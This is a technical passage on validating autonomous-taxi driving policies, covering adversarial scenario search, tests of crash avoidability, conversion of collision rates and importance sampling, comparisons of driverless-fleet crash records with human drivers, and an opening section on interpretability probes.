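The simplest way to search for rare failures is to edit a recorded path. An engineer can take a car that crossed a junction two seconds before the ego vehicle and delay it by two seconds, or bend its path into the ego vehicle's lane. Edits are easy to make and explain, but the edited car does not react to the ego vehicle, and a careless bend may require more grip than real tyres have.

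Optimization searches for dangerous scenarios that an engineer would otherwise have to guess. A program varies the other car's steering and acceleration at each step and keeps the changes that bring the two vehicles closer together. A tool called KING does this by using the equations of vehicle motion to calculate how a small change in each action would affect the outcome.

The company can also train an adversary, a network that earns reward when the ego vehicle is in danger. Arthanari, Dharmadurai and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Policy Optimization–Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Test Case Generation*, trained such a network with PPO in the CARLA simulator. It changes the traffic density, the behaviour of other vehicles and the weather. Its reward rises with risk and coverage and falls with similarity to earlier tests. They report detecting 38% more safety-critical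 events than random and rule-based testing. But the reward has no term for whether a scenario is plausible or a crash is avoidable, so some of the extra events may be crashes that no driver could have prevented.

Finally, the company can sample many possible futures from a generative traffic model and favour those that go badly for the ego vehicle. The samples start out resembling real driving, because the model learned from recordings.

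### A cut-in, step by step

ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), guides a generative model in this way. It trains the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G_\psi}\big[-J(\pi_\theta, Y)\big]\;-\;\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G_\psi\,\|\,G_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the other car's path, $G_\psi$ is the traffic model under training, and $J$ is the total reward that the driving policy $\pi_\theta$ earns when the other car follows that path. The first term favours paths that cause the policy to do badly. The second keeps behaviour plausible by penalising divergence from $G_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model trained on ordinary traffic. The optimal model multiplies each path's probability under $G_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $\exp(-J/\tau)$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

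Suppose the taxi is doing 14 m/s and a car in the next lane is slightly ahead at the same speed. The figures below are invented, with $\tau = 0.25$.

| What the other car does | Original probability | Taxi's reward $J$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 90% | 1.0 | 52% |
| Moves in 12 metres ahead and brakes | 9% | 0.7 | 17% |
| Moves in 4 metres ahead and brakes | 1% | 0 | 31% |
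| Jumps sideways into the taxi | 0.0001% | 0 | 0.003% |

The close cut-in becomes 31 times as likely, while the probability of the impossible jump remains negligible. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 would give the close cut-in almost all the probability. In the ADV-0 experiments, very low values of $\tau$ made training worse, probably because the attacks were too hard for the policy before it had learned much.

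ADV-0 estimates the reward for each candidate path from its overlaps with the ego vehicle's recent routes in the same scene, because running the policy against every path would be slow. It then trains the traffic model on pairs of paths, making the more harmful path in each pair more likely. Since the reward covers progress and comfort as well as safety, the search also finds cases where the policy stalls at a junction.

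### Crashes that nobody could avoid

The number of crashes that a search produces is a poor measure of its quality. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports these results for a trained PPO policy in WOMD scenes:

| Source of danger | Scenes with a crash |
|---|---|
| None (log replay) | 16.8% |
| GOOSE (adversary trained by reinforcement learning) | 13.9% |
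| KING | 21.3% |
| CAT (picks the sampled path most likely to collide) | 36.8% |
| ADV-0 | 40.7% |
| Hand-written heuristic | 69.6% |

The paper describes ADV-0 as consistently better than its competitors at exposing weaknesses, but the heuristic caused far more crashes. Whether the heuristic was a better test depends on how many of those crashes a good driver could have avoided.

In the cut-in example, suppose both vehicles brake at 6 m/s², but the taxi's brakes take hold half a second after the other car's. The taxi then travels seven metres further before stopping. If the car cut in 12 metres ahead, the taxi stops five metres behind it. If the car cut in four metres ahead, the taxi hits it about 1.6 seconds after the car starts braking, however good the policy is. The plausibility term does not rule this out, because people sometimes cut in that closely.

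A braking calculation like this is the quickest test of avoidability, but the result depends on when the calculation starts. Suppose the other car drifted towards the lane line for a second before cutting in. If the taxi had slowed at 2 m/s² during that second, it would have stopped with more than three metres to spare. A test that starts at the cut-in would therefore count the crash as unavoidable, even though an attentive driver would have prevented it.

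The company can also put a reference driver in the taxi's place and check whether that driver crashes too. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison during training, measuring how much worse the current planner does than an earlier version of itself under the same attack. This stops scenes that no planner could handle from dominating the training, but if both versions share a weakness, the difference is zero. A safety test therefore needs a reference driver that the company has separately shown to be careful and competent.

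Another test is to rewind the scene and drive it differently. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this when a self-play policy crashes, leaves the road or runs out of time. The program uses the critic's estimates to choose a stored moment, up to six seconds earlier, when the situation had not yet deteriorated too far. From there it tries five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other vehicles react. A retry succeeds only if the vehicle reaches its goal cleanly and on time, without causing a new or earlier collision or road departure for anyone else. The program then repeats the best retry with fresh random draws to rule out luck.

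At least one retry succeeded in 41% of the searches, and 88% of the chosen retries succeeded again. About 36% of the searched failures therefore had a repeatable remedy. The other 64% may also have been avoidable, since the program tried only five styles from a single starting point.

An avoidability test checks whether a reference driver could have avoided each crash that a search finds. Depending on the reference driver, the test can count too few failures or too many. Suppose a search finds 1,000 crashes, and a careful driver could have avoided 200 of them. With no test, a company would count all 1,000 as failures and might retrain the policy to keep needlessly large gaps. With a reference driver that avoids only half of the 200, it would count 100 failures and wrongly dismiss the other 100 as unavoidable. A reference driver that is given the other car's path in advance could avoid crashes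 that nobody could have anticipated, so the company would count too many failures. The reference driver should therefore get only the information that the policy had at each moment.

### Plausible cars in implausible scenes

Checks on speed, acceleration and turning radius remove physically impossible motion. Judging whether a person would make the remaining manoeuvres is harder. For this, ADV-0 relies on probabilities from a traffic model trained on WOMD. Because WOMD has too few hard stops, the model may rate a real emergency stop as implausible, and the search will then avoid it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that learned models of traffic can look plausible while missing rare interactions, unusual road users or the effects of the ego vehicle's behaviour. The company should compare the manoeuvres its model rejects with local crash records, and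 keep any that appear there.

Several cars can also each behave plausibly while their combined behavior is implausible. If one driver in 1,000 brakes for no reason and one in 1,000 swerves without looking, both will happen together about one time in a million, assuming they are independent. Nie and colleagues limit their attacks to two vehicles and use the second only when they expect it to add to the danger. Their more aggressive searches caused more disruption, but also made the traffic less realistic and produced more signs of collisions among the background vehicles.

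The ADV-0 paper offers a mathematical guarantee that a policy's reward in real traffic will be no lower than its reward under attack minus

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible total reward. With a discount of 0.99 and a divergence of just 0.01, this subtracts 14 times the largest possible reward, so the guarantee is empty. It also assumes that the original traffic model closely matches real traffic. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the guarantee covers only events that the model can represent.

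### What happens when the failures go back into training

Searching for failures can also help improve a policy. Four methods from 2026 train on difficult situations, and their results vary more than a reader would expect from their headline scores.

| Method | Difficult or unfamiliar cases, without → with the method | Ordinary driving, without → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| CounterPlay | At-fault collisions on Interactive1k: 3.75% → 2.57% | Score on Random1k: 66.8 → 75.9 |
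| ADV-0, with PPO | Crashes under CAT's attacks: 38.0% → 26.0% | Crashes in log replay: 22.9% → 19.3% |
| World models as adversaries | Score on InterPlan's long-tail set: 34.9 → 40.7 | Score on random nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic: 90.0 → 90.7 |
| Uncertainty-driven self-play | Collisions on nuPlan, without training on it: 9.61% → 9.53% | Collisions on WOMD: 1.92% → 2.25% |

CounterPlay starts with a PPO policy trained for 100 billion steps of self-play and trains it for another billion. The policy learns to imitate the successful retries while keeping its normal reward weights. Wei and colleagues tested it on Interactive1k with eight kinds of traffic, for a total of 8,000 runs. Most of the original policy's failures were timeouts, and CounterPlay turned 46% of them into clean arrivals, while the same amount of extra PPO training fixed only 5%. CounterPlay fixed about 850 runs, but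 the new policy failed in about 270 runs that the original had completed.

The safety gain is less clear. Extra PPO training alone cut at-fault collisions to 2.17%, lower than CounterPlay's 2.57%, but CounterPlay did better when both policies drove with more aggressive reward weights, at 1.92% against 3.12%. CounterPlay also introduced new collisions. It turned 38.9% of the runs in which the original policy had caused a collision into clean arrivals, so at most 2.29% of all runs could have had an at-fault collision under both policies. The rest of CounterPlay's 2.57%, at least 0.28% of all runs, must come from runs in which the original policy had caused no collision. The company should therefore compare releases run by run as well as by their totals.

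Crash rates fell in both attacked and ordinary scenes after ADV-0 training, but the policies were weak to begin with. The reported running times imply about a million training steps, compared with billions in modern self-play, and the best PPO version still crashed in almost a fifth of replayed scenes. A stronger policy might gain much less. The most convincing result comes from dangerous scenes found in WOMD rather than generated. With reactive traffic, the lowest time to collision in these scenes averaged 0.99 seconds after ADV-0 training, compared with 0.59 seconds after training on replay alone.

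Nie and colleagues turn a learned traffic model into an adversary by adding an input that sets whether each simulated car attacks. They measure an attacker's contribution by switching it back to normal driving and recording how the ego vehicle's result changes. They then freeze the attackers and retrain Plan-R1, a planner that generates its path step by step, with a penalty that keeps its ordinary driving close to the original. Removing the penalty raised the score on hard nuPlan scenes by 0.15 points but lowered the score on random scenes by 2.1 points.

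The rule-based planner PDM still outperformed the retrained planner in rare situations, scoring 45.9 on InterPlan's long-tail set. The attackers are also fairly mild. They lowered the scores of all seven planners, from an average of 70.2 to 67.5, mostly by slowing the planners down and reducing their time to collision. Two planners had slightly better collision scores under attack than in normal traffic.

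*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* gives half of the vehicles extra reward for making their three nearest neighbours more uncertain, so it needs no separate adversary. The program measures uncertainty by running the network five times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. It rewards only increases in uncertainty, because otherwise a vehicle could earn reward just by approaching a neighbour that was already uncertain.

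This method improved how often vehicles reached their goals, but collisions and road departures both rose on WOMD. The researchers also claim a 17% lower failure rate on WOMD, based on a score that counts vehicles reaching their goals without a collision. That score is 99.41%, so at most 0.59% of vehicles could have collided, yet the reported collision rate is 2.25%. The two figures must count different things, and a safety assessor should not accept the improvement until the researchers explain the discrepancy.

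### Keeping the test generator separate

Once the company has used a scenario to repair a policy, that scenario can no longer show that the policy is safe. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy regained its perfect score on the 13 altered scenes after extra training on them, but it may have learned those scenes instead of the general skill. The company should keep repaired scenarios as regression tests, which every later release must pass, and look elsewhere for evidence of safety.

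New scenarios from the same generator are better, but they leave out the same kinds of situations. A policy trained against single attackers could pass thousands of new single-attacker tests and still fail when two cars close in. Testing with other generators reduces this problem. The PPO policy trained with ADV-0 crashed in 27.0% of scenes under ADV-0's attacks, and in 25.0% to 26.8% under three other kinds of attack. It had apparently learned more than how to counter one adversary, although all the tests used WOMD scenes in one simulator.

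Wei and colleagues kept their test scenes out of training, but the training and test traffic partly overlapped. The network that CounterPlay starts from also drives the cautious, normal and aggressive test traffic, and the retries use the benchmark's reward weights for those styles. The overlap probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the gains over continued PPO were largest with log replay, IDM and SMART traffic.

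As in AMLAS-RL, a separate team should run the tests. It should use a different search method, a definition of failure that does not depend on the reward, and a different traffic model, preferably one trained on recordings from streets where the company operates. Developers can receive failure counts for each hazard category without seeing the scenes. If they need a scene to diagnose a fault, the test team should permanently release it for training and replace it with a new one.

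Even a hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers submit 20 versions of a policy and release the one with the best hidden score, they have tuned the policy to the test without seeing it. The test team should record every use and reserve one set of scenarios for the final candidate. It should also run a new search on each release, because attacks designed for the old policy may miss the new one's weaknesses.

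### When the search finds nothing

A search may find no failures because the policy is good or because the search is poor. GOOSE's attacks caused crashes in fewer scenes than unedited replay did, so a team that relied on GOOSE alone could have concluded that the PPO policy withstood attack well. Using quick estimates to choose what to simulate can also hide failures. When researchers checked ADV-0's quick reward estimate against full simulations, the most harmful path was among its top four choices in 84% of cases. In the other 16%, a search that simulated only those four would have missed it.

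With random search, the company can calculate how large a region of failures it would probably have found. Suppose it describes each cut-in by four numbers: the gap, the speed difference, the braking rate and the time the car takes to change lanes. If the policy fails only within a particular tenth of the range of each number, the failures occupy one ten-thousandth of the space. A search of 30,000 random cut-ins has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. With six numbers instead of four, the region shrinks to one millionth of the space, and the chance drops to 3%.

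Guided search often needs fewer runs, but this calculation doesn't apply to it, because each run depends on the results of earlier ones. The company can measure how well the search works by planting faults in copies of the policy, such as a delayed response to cars from the left, and counting how many the search finds within its budget. If it finds 18 of 20 planted faults but none in the real policy, that is fairly good evidence that the real policy has no faults of those kinds.

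The policy's own uncertainty can help testers decide where to search first. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, the most uncertain tenth of about 113,000 vehicle runs had a failure rate of 15.0%, compared with 1.0% for the least uncertain tenth. The least uncertain tenth still included more than 100 failures, so testers should also search some scenes chosen at random.

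A report of a clean search should state what the company searched and how hard. It might read:

In 30,000 random cut-ins by a single car on dry roads, with gaps of 5 to 30 metres and braking of up to 8 m/s², release 1.0 had no collision that the reference driver avoided.

The search result supports a claim only about single cars cutting in on dry roads, within the ranges of speed and distance tested. It provides no evidence about wet roads, cyclists or two cars cutting in together. It also doesn't give a collision rate, because the search sampled those ranges evenly and real cut-ins are not evenly distributed. A fault triggered by one in ten thousand combinations of speed and distance could still cause frequent crashes if local drivers often cut in that way.

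## Turning test results into a collision-rate claim

The fourth leaf of the taxi company's claim tree needs a collision rate for ordinary driving, with a stated level of confidence. Benchmarks count collisions per scene, but people compare drivers by collisions per hour or per kilometre, so the company has to convert the benchmark rate.

In the 10,000 held-out scenes of Cornelisse and colleagues' 2025 study, an average of 0.44% of vehicles collided. If every vehicle drove for the full nine seconds, each collision took

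$$\frac{9\ \text{s}}{0.0044} \approx 2{,}045\ \text{s} \approx 34\ \text{minutes}$$

of driving, or about 20 km at an assumed 10 m/s. The researchers' own figure of one crash every 30 minutes matches the 0.5% rate they found after leaving out vehicles that started beside their goals.

The assumptions in the conversion add more uncertainty than sampling error does. The published spread across scenes gives a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 40 minutes between collisions. But the simulator removes a vehicle when it reaches its goal, so many vehicles drove for less than nine seconds. In Cornelisse and colleagues' 2026 study, the plain self-play policy finished in 38 steps on average. If the 2025 vehicles were as quick, they drove for only 3.8 seconds on average, and the policy crashed about once every 14 minutes.

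The collision rate also depends on how it is averaged. Averaging over scenes gives a collision in a two-vehicle scene more weight than one in a crowded scene. When Cornelisse and colleagues weighted all vehicles equally, the collision rate on the training scenes fell from 0.38% to 0.26%, which lengthens the interval between collisions from 39 to 58 minutes. The company can avoid both problems by recording how long and how far each vehicle drove, then dividing total collisions by total hours or kilometres.

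### Choosing the human figure

Cornelisse and colleagues cite much the same human crash rates as Gigaflow's developers: one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, and one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States. The policy's 20 km is about 1/1,200 of the first distance and 1/40,000 of the second, so it is far worse than human drivers on either measure. For a policy close to human ability, the choice of benchmark could decide whether it rates as better or worse than human drivers.

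Most of the difference between the two human figures probably comes from which crashes they include, rather than from San Francisco's difficult streets. The San Francisco figure comes from recordings of human ride-hail driving and the national one from police reports. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives a police-reported rate for the San Francisco urban area, excluding freeways, that works out at one crash involvement per 670,000 km, 27 times the distance in the ride-hail figure.

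Many crashes never reach the police. *Safety Impact*, Waymo's public page of crash statistics, cites a government estimate that police records miss 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes, though another passage on the page gives 69.7% for property damage. But a simulator records every contact between two bounding boxes, however light.

Collision rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Waymo converts these totals to 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The 800,000 km figure is close to the first rate, but a test that counts each vehicle's collisions should use the second, which is about one per 490,000 km. Using the first rate instead would make a policy look almost twice as bad as it is.

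Careful benchmarks for the same city can differ. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. With these benchmarks, Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's count and 76% fewer by the IIHS count.

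The taxi company's top claim refers to a careful and competent driver, but these figures all cover drivers in general. Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver when testing collision avoidance, but it has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The taxi company therefore has to set a target stricter than the average human rate and justify how much stricter it is.

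### How much failure-free driving is enough

Suppose a policy fails in each independent trial with probability $p$. The chance that it passes all $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

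By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$. Zero collisions in the usual benchmark's 10,000 scenes would therefore show only, with 95% confidence, that the policy collides in fewer than about three scenes per 10,000, or less than once per 8.3 hours of driving.

To claim a given average time between failures, the company needs three times that many hours without a failure. Topan and colleagues apply this to a sample requirement of at most one serious conflict at junctions per 20,000 hours, which takes 60,000 hours without an error. They put the fatality rate for human drivers between one per million hours and one per ten million hours, and say that developers often make the target about ten times stricter to allow for impaired drivers and other uncertainties. To show fewer than one fatality per ten million hours, a company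 would need about 30 million hours without one, and a single car driving day and night would take about 3,400 years to complete them.

A test that allows no failures can easily reject a good policy. Allowing a few failures makes this less likely but requires a longer test.

| Failures allowed | Driving needed, as a multiple of the claimed interval | Chance of passing if the policy is twice as safe as the claim | Chance of passing if it is ten times as safe |
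|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 57% | Over 99% |

The company has to choose a row before the test begins. If it plans for no failures, sees one, and then extends the test until the numbers look acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

### Thirty million hours in a simulator

A simulator that runs a million steps a second, each covering a tenth of a second, produces about 28 hours of driving every second, or 30 million hours in 12.5 days. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* reports that PufferDrive exceeds a million steps a second, but that running and training the network cut the speed to about 46,000 on one modest graphics card. At that speed, 30 million hours would take about nine months. A test needs no training updates, and several machines can share the work, so computing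 power is not the main obstacle.

The main obstacle is the limited amount of recorded driving. WOMD has 574 hours, so a 30-million-hour test would repeat it about 52,000 times. If the policy always takes its most probable action and the traffic replays its log, every repetition is identical and adds no information. Randomly varying the traffic makes repetition more useful, because it shows how often the policy fails in the recorded situations, but it doesn't add new kinds of situation. Even if the 574 hours were a random sample of the city's driving, a perfect result would show only that situations the policy cannot handle arise less than once in 191 hours.

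The rule of three also assumes independent trials, but every simulated run shares the simulator's errors. Suppose cyclists swerving around potholes cause a real crash once per 100,000 hours, and simulated cyclists never swerve. There would be no such crashes in 30 million simulated hours, while a real fleet driving for as long would have about 300. More runs make the estimate of the simulator's collision rate more precise, but they don't bring that rate closer to the real one.

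Simulators also produce false collisions. At V-Max's rate of about one every 24 minutes, 30 million hours would contain 75 million of them, and the company would have to separate them from the real failures.

### Importance sampling

Most simulated hours are uneventful, so a test can be far more efficient if it concentrates on dangerous scenes and then corrects for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. If $p(x)$ is the probability of scene $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

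$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $f(x_i)$ is 1 if the policy fails in scene $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. A failure in a scene that the test made 5,000 times too common counts for one 5,000th as much.

Suppose close cut-ins make up one in 10,000 scenes on the road, and the company makes them half of a 10,000-scene test. The results below are invented.

| Scene | Share on the road | Share in the test | Weight | Failures | Contribution to the estimate |
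|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 100 of 5,000 | 2 per million scenes |
| Anything else | 99.99% | 50% | 2 | 0 of 5,000 | 0 |

The estimate is two failures per million scenes, or one per 1,250 hours, with a margin of about 20% either way. Random sampling would need about 50 million scenes to find as many failures.

The margin is misleading, however, because it leaves out uncertainty about how often close cut-ins occur. If they make up one scene in 1,000 in this city, the true failure rate is ten times higher. This error is quite likely with a traffic model based on WOMD, which has too few short headways. The company should measure the frequency on the streets where it operates and include the uncertainty of that measurement in the failure rate. If it found ten close cut-ins in 100,000 recorded scenes, the 95% range for their frequency would be about 5 to 18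 per 100,000, and the failure rate could be from one to nearly four per million.

The ordinary scenes are a larger problem. A single failure among them would add 200 per million to the estimate, a hundred times the contribution of all the cut-ins. Even if the policy passes all 5,000 ordinary scenes, the rule of three only puts its failure rate there below about 600 per million. The test measures the risk from cut-ins well, but it can't support a total of two per million unless the company has other evidence that the policy handles everything else.

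*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) stresses that choosing which scenes to oversample is the hard part. Early studies handled simple lane changes and car following, where sampling around one cluster of dangerous scenes was enough. When failures have several causes, a test centred on one of them can miss the others. A known remedy is to find the most likely scene in each dangerous region and sample around each of these scenes.

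Reinforcement learning can also choose the dangerous scenes. The best-known example, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023), trained the surrounding traffic to challenge the vehicle under test. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this because crashes are so rare that almost every step is irrelevant to them. The dense version removes the steps in which nothing critical happens and joins up the rest, so the network learns only from moments that could affect whether a crash follows. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) used similar ideas to adapt the test environment to the particular vehicle.

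More recent methods such as ADV-0 use generated dangerous scenarios mainly to find failures and retrain the policy. Their crash rates under attack are not crash rates on the road. To convert them, a developer would need the probability of each attack both in real traffic and in the test. In the earlier cut-in example, the adversary raised the probability of a close cut-in from 1% to 31%, so each resulting crash in the test should count as about a thirtieth of a crash.

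### Reused tests and lucky training runs

The rule of three applies to one policy tested once. Suppose the company trains 20 versions, each just unsafe enough to have a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The company would be badly wrong to release a version that passed and claim 95% confidence in its safety.

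If the company knows how many versions it will try, it can divide the 5% error allowance among them. With 20 versions, each gets 0.25%, and the bound rises from $3/n$ to $6/n$, so the test has to be twice as long to reach the same bound. Simulation makes the longer test easy to run. Counting the versions honestly is harder, because every change that developers made after seeing a result on the test scenes counts as another version. Published research has the same problem, since many teams report results on WOMD's validation scenes and later teams build on the methods that scored well there.

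The collision rate also depends on chance during training. PPO starts from random weights and samples random actions, so two runs with the same settings but different random seeds produce different policies. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* reports four runs of each method. Ordinary self-play had an average collision rate of 1.92% on WOMD, with a standard deviation of 0.19 percentage points between runs, so a fifth run could plausibly have a rate anywhere between 1.2% and 2.6%.

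The researchers mark the new method's higher score as statistically significant, but not its higher collision rate. However, based on the published averages and the spread between runs, the increase in collisions is 2.6 times its standard error, compared with 2.1 times for the increase in score, so the increase in collisions is the clearer result.

Although the company will release one network rather than an average of four, the spread between seeds is worth reporting because it shows how much the collision rate might change by chance at the next retraining. It is reasonable to train several seeds and release the best, but each seed counts as an attempt, so the selected network needs a fresh test.

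### How severe the collisions are

The company's top claim is about injuries, but benchmarks mostly count a scraped bumper and a high-speed crash alike. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes, neither vehicle's speed changed by more than 1 mph. (This leaves out crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.) The change in speed, called *delta-V*, is one of the best predictors of injury in a crash between vehicles. If two vehicles with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ collide head-on or from behind at closing speed $u$ and don't bounce apart, the first vehicle's speed changes by

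$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,u.$$

When a car hits another of equal mass at a closing speed of 40 km/h, its change in velocity (delta-V) is 20 km/h. If it hits a lorry ten times as heavy, its delta-V is 36 km/h. A simulator can calculate delta-V for every collision, and the company can then use published injury data to estimate how many of its simulated collisions would hurt someone. For pedestrians, the company should use the speed at impact instead, because a car barely slows when it hits one.

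Severity can change which policy looks safer. In Cornelisse and colleagues' 2026 study, half an hour of human data cut replay collisions by only about a quarter. But if the study's severity figures cover all of those collisions, those with a speed change above 15 mph fell from about six per 1,000 scenes to fewer than one.

The overall rate can also be acceptable when the pattern of crashes is not. Topan and colleagues cite safety researcher Philip Koopman's example of a vehicle that is safer than human drivers overall but whose crashes mostly involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. The company should therefore report separate injury rates for passengers, people in other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

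### What driverless fleets have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

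These are a company's figures about its own product, but outside researchers broadly agree. Teoh and colleagues read reports of crashes between 2021 and 2024 and kept those a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

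Crashes involving driverless cars injure people less often partly because the cars often travel empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the severity of crashes involving driverless vehicles and human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but not evidence of better driving.

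The IIHS data contained no deaths, but Waymo covered too few miles for this to show that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. Human drivers on comparable roads had one fatal crash involvement per 45 million miles, so they would be expected to have about one over the same distance. By the rule of three, 50 million miles without a death shows only that Waymo's rate is below one per 17 million miles.

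This record supports the claim that a driverless taxi can be safer than the average human driver on some city streets, but it provides very little evidence about the taxi company's policy. The results are for Waymo's complete system, including its sensors, maps, remote assistance and release process, on the streets where it operates. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to Waymo's own future locations, let alone to other companies. Even figures for "driverless vehicles" in general are mostly about Waymo. Under the stricter of Jang's two definitions, 455 of 456 driverless crashes involved its cars. Other operators do not publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

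Before releasing new software, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether the software is safe enough. It uses its crash record only later, to check that process.

The taxi company will have to build its own driving record. The table gives the distance it would have to drive without a crash of each kind to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate for that kind is below the human rate. The table is based on a fleet of 100 taxis that each drive 160 km a day.

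| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Source of the human rate | Distance needed | Time for 100 taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 4.06 | Teoh and colleagues | 1.2 million km | 2.5 months |
| Any injury | 1.49 | Teoh and colleagues | 3.2 million km | 7 months |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | Waymo | 23 million km | 4 years |
| Death | 0.022 | Teoh and colleagues | 219 million km | 37 years |

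Even an excellent fleet would often fail these tests, because other drivers would run into it. At the police-reportable crash rate that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo, a fleet would have a 39% chance of completing the first 1.2 million km without a crash. The company should therefore plan for a longer test that allows some crashes.

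## Using interpretability findings as evidence

A taxi fleet can drive 1.2 million km without a crash either because its policy predicts what other drivers will do or because no driver happened to do anything unusual. Interpretability researchers try to tell these cases apart by studying what happens inside the network. *Mechanistic interpretability*, the most ambitious branch of the field, is the search for the causal mechanisms that determine a model's output. According to *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), relatively little of this work has dealt with robots.

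### Four jobs for internal evidence

Findings about a network's internals could serve four purposes in the taxi company's safety case, but each purpose requires something more before the findings count as evidence.

| Job | Example of a finding | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal hazards to test | The network barely registers cars approaching from behind | Simulated drives with cars approaching from behind |
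| Support a claim about why the policy behaves safely | The policy slows because it predicts a cut-in | A test that removes the prediction and checks whether the slowing stops |
| Warn of danger during a drive | The network expects an empty lane, but the tracker reports a car there | The rates of missed and false warnings |
| Explain an incident | The network registered the pedestrian two seconds before impact | A rerun of the incident with only that factor changed |

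Interpretability findings are easiest to use for revealing hazards, because a false lead wastes only some test runs. A warning signal has to meet a much higher standard. Suppose one scene in 100,000 leads to a collision, and a monitor detects 80% of these but also raises an alarm in 1% of harmless scenes. Only about one alarm in 1,250 would precede a collision, and a taxi driving eight hours a day would have 32 false alarms a day. The same calculation applies to other run-time monitors.

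Interpretability findings cannot establish a limit on a policy's failure rate, because that requires counting outcomes. Suppose the network registers a dangerous car in time in 99% of scenes. The policy might never crash, if it brakes hard enough in the other 1%, or it might crash in far more than 1% of scenes, if it often registers the car and then responds badly.

### Reading predictions from a PPO policy

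*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for the taxi company because one of the policies it examines was trained by PPO on WOMD scenes. It investigates whether such policies predict where other vehicles will go or merely follow rules of thumb that usually work.

The main tool was the *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations (the numbers its layers compute) to test what information they hold. To train one, researchers run the policy through many scenes, store the activations, and label each set with a fact about the scene, such as where a nearby car was two seconds later. The probe then learns to predict the label from weighted sums of the activations, while the policy's weights stay fixed.

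Jeon and colleagues divided the area extending 50 metres ahead, behind and to each side of the ego vehicle into an 8 by 8 grid. They trained the probe to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. For comparison, they trained a second probe on the policy's raw input. A network cannot add information about other cars that its input lacks, so the difference in performance between the probes shows how much easier the network has made it to predict the future position.

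They scored each probe by F1, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and averaged the scores over the squares. The table gives the PPO policy's F1 gain over raw input, in percentage points, and its collision rate on unseen scenes.

| Training scenes | Gain at 1 s | Gain at 2 s | Gain at 3 s | Gain at 4 s | Vehicles that collided |
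|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.0% |
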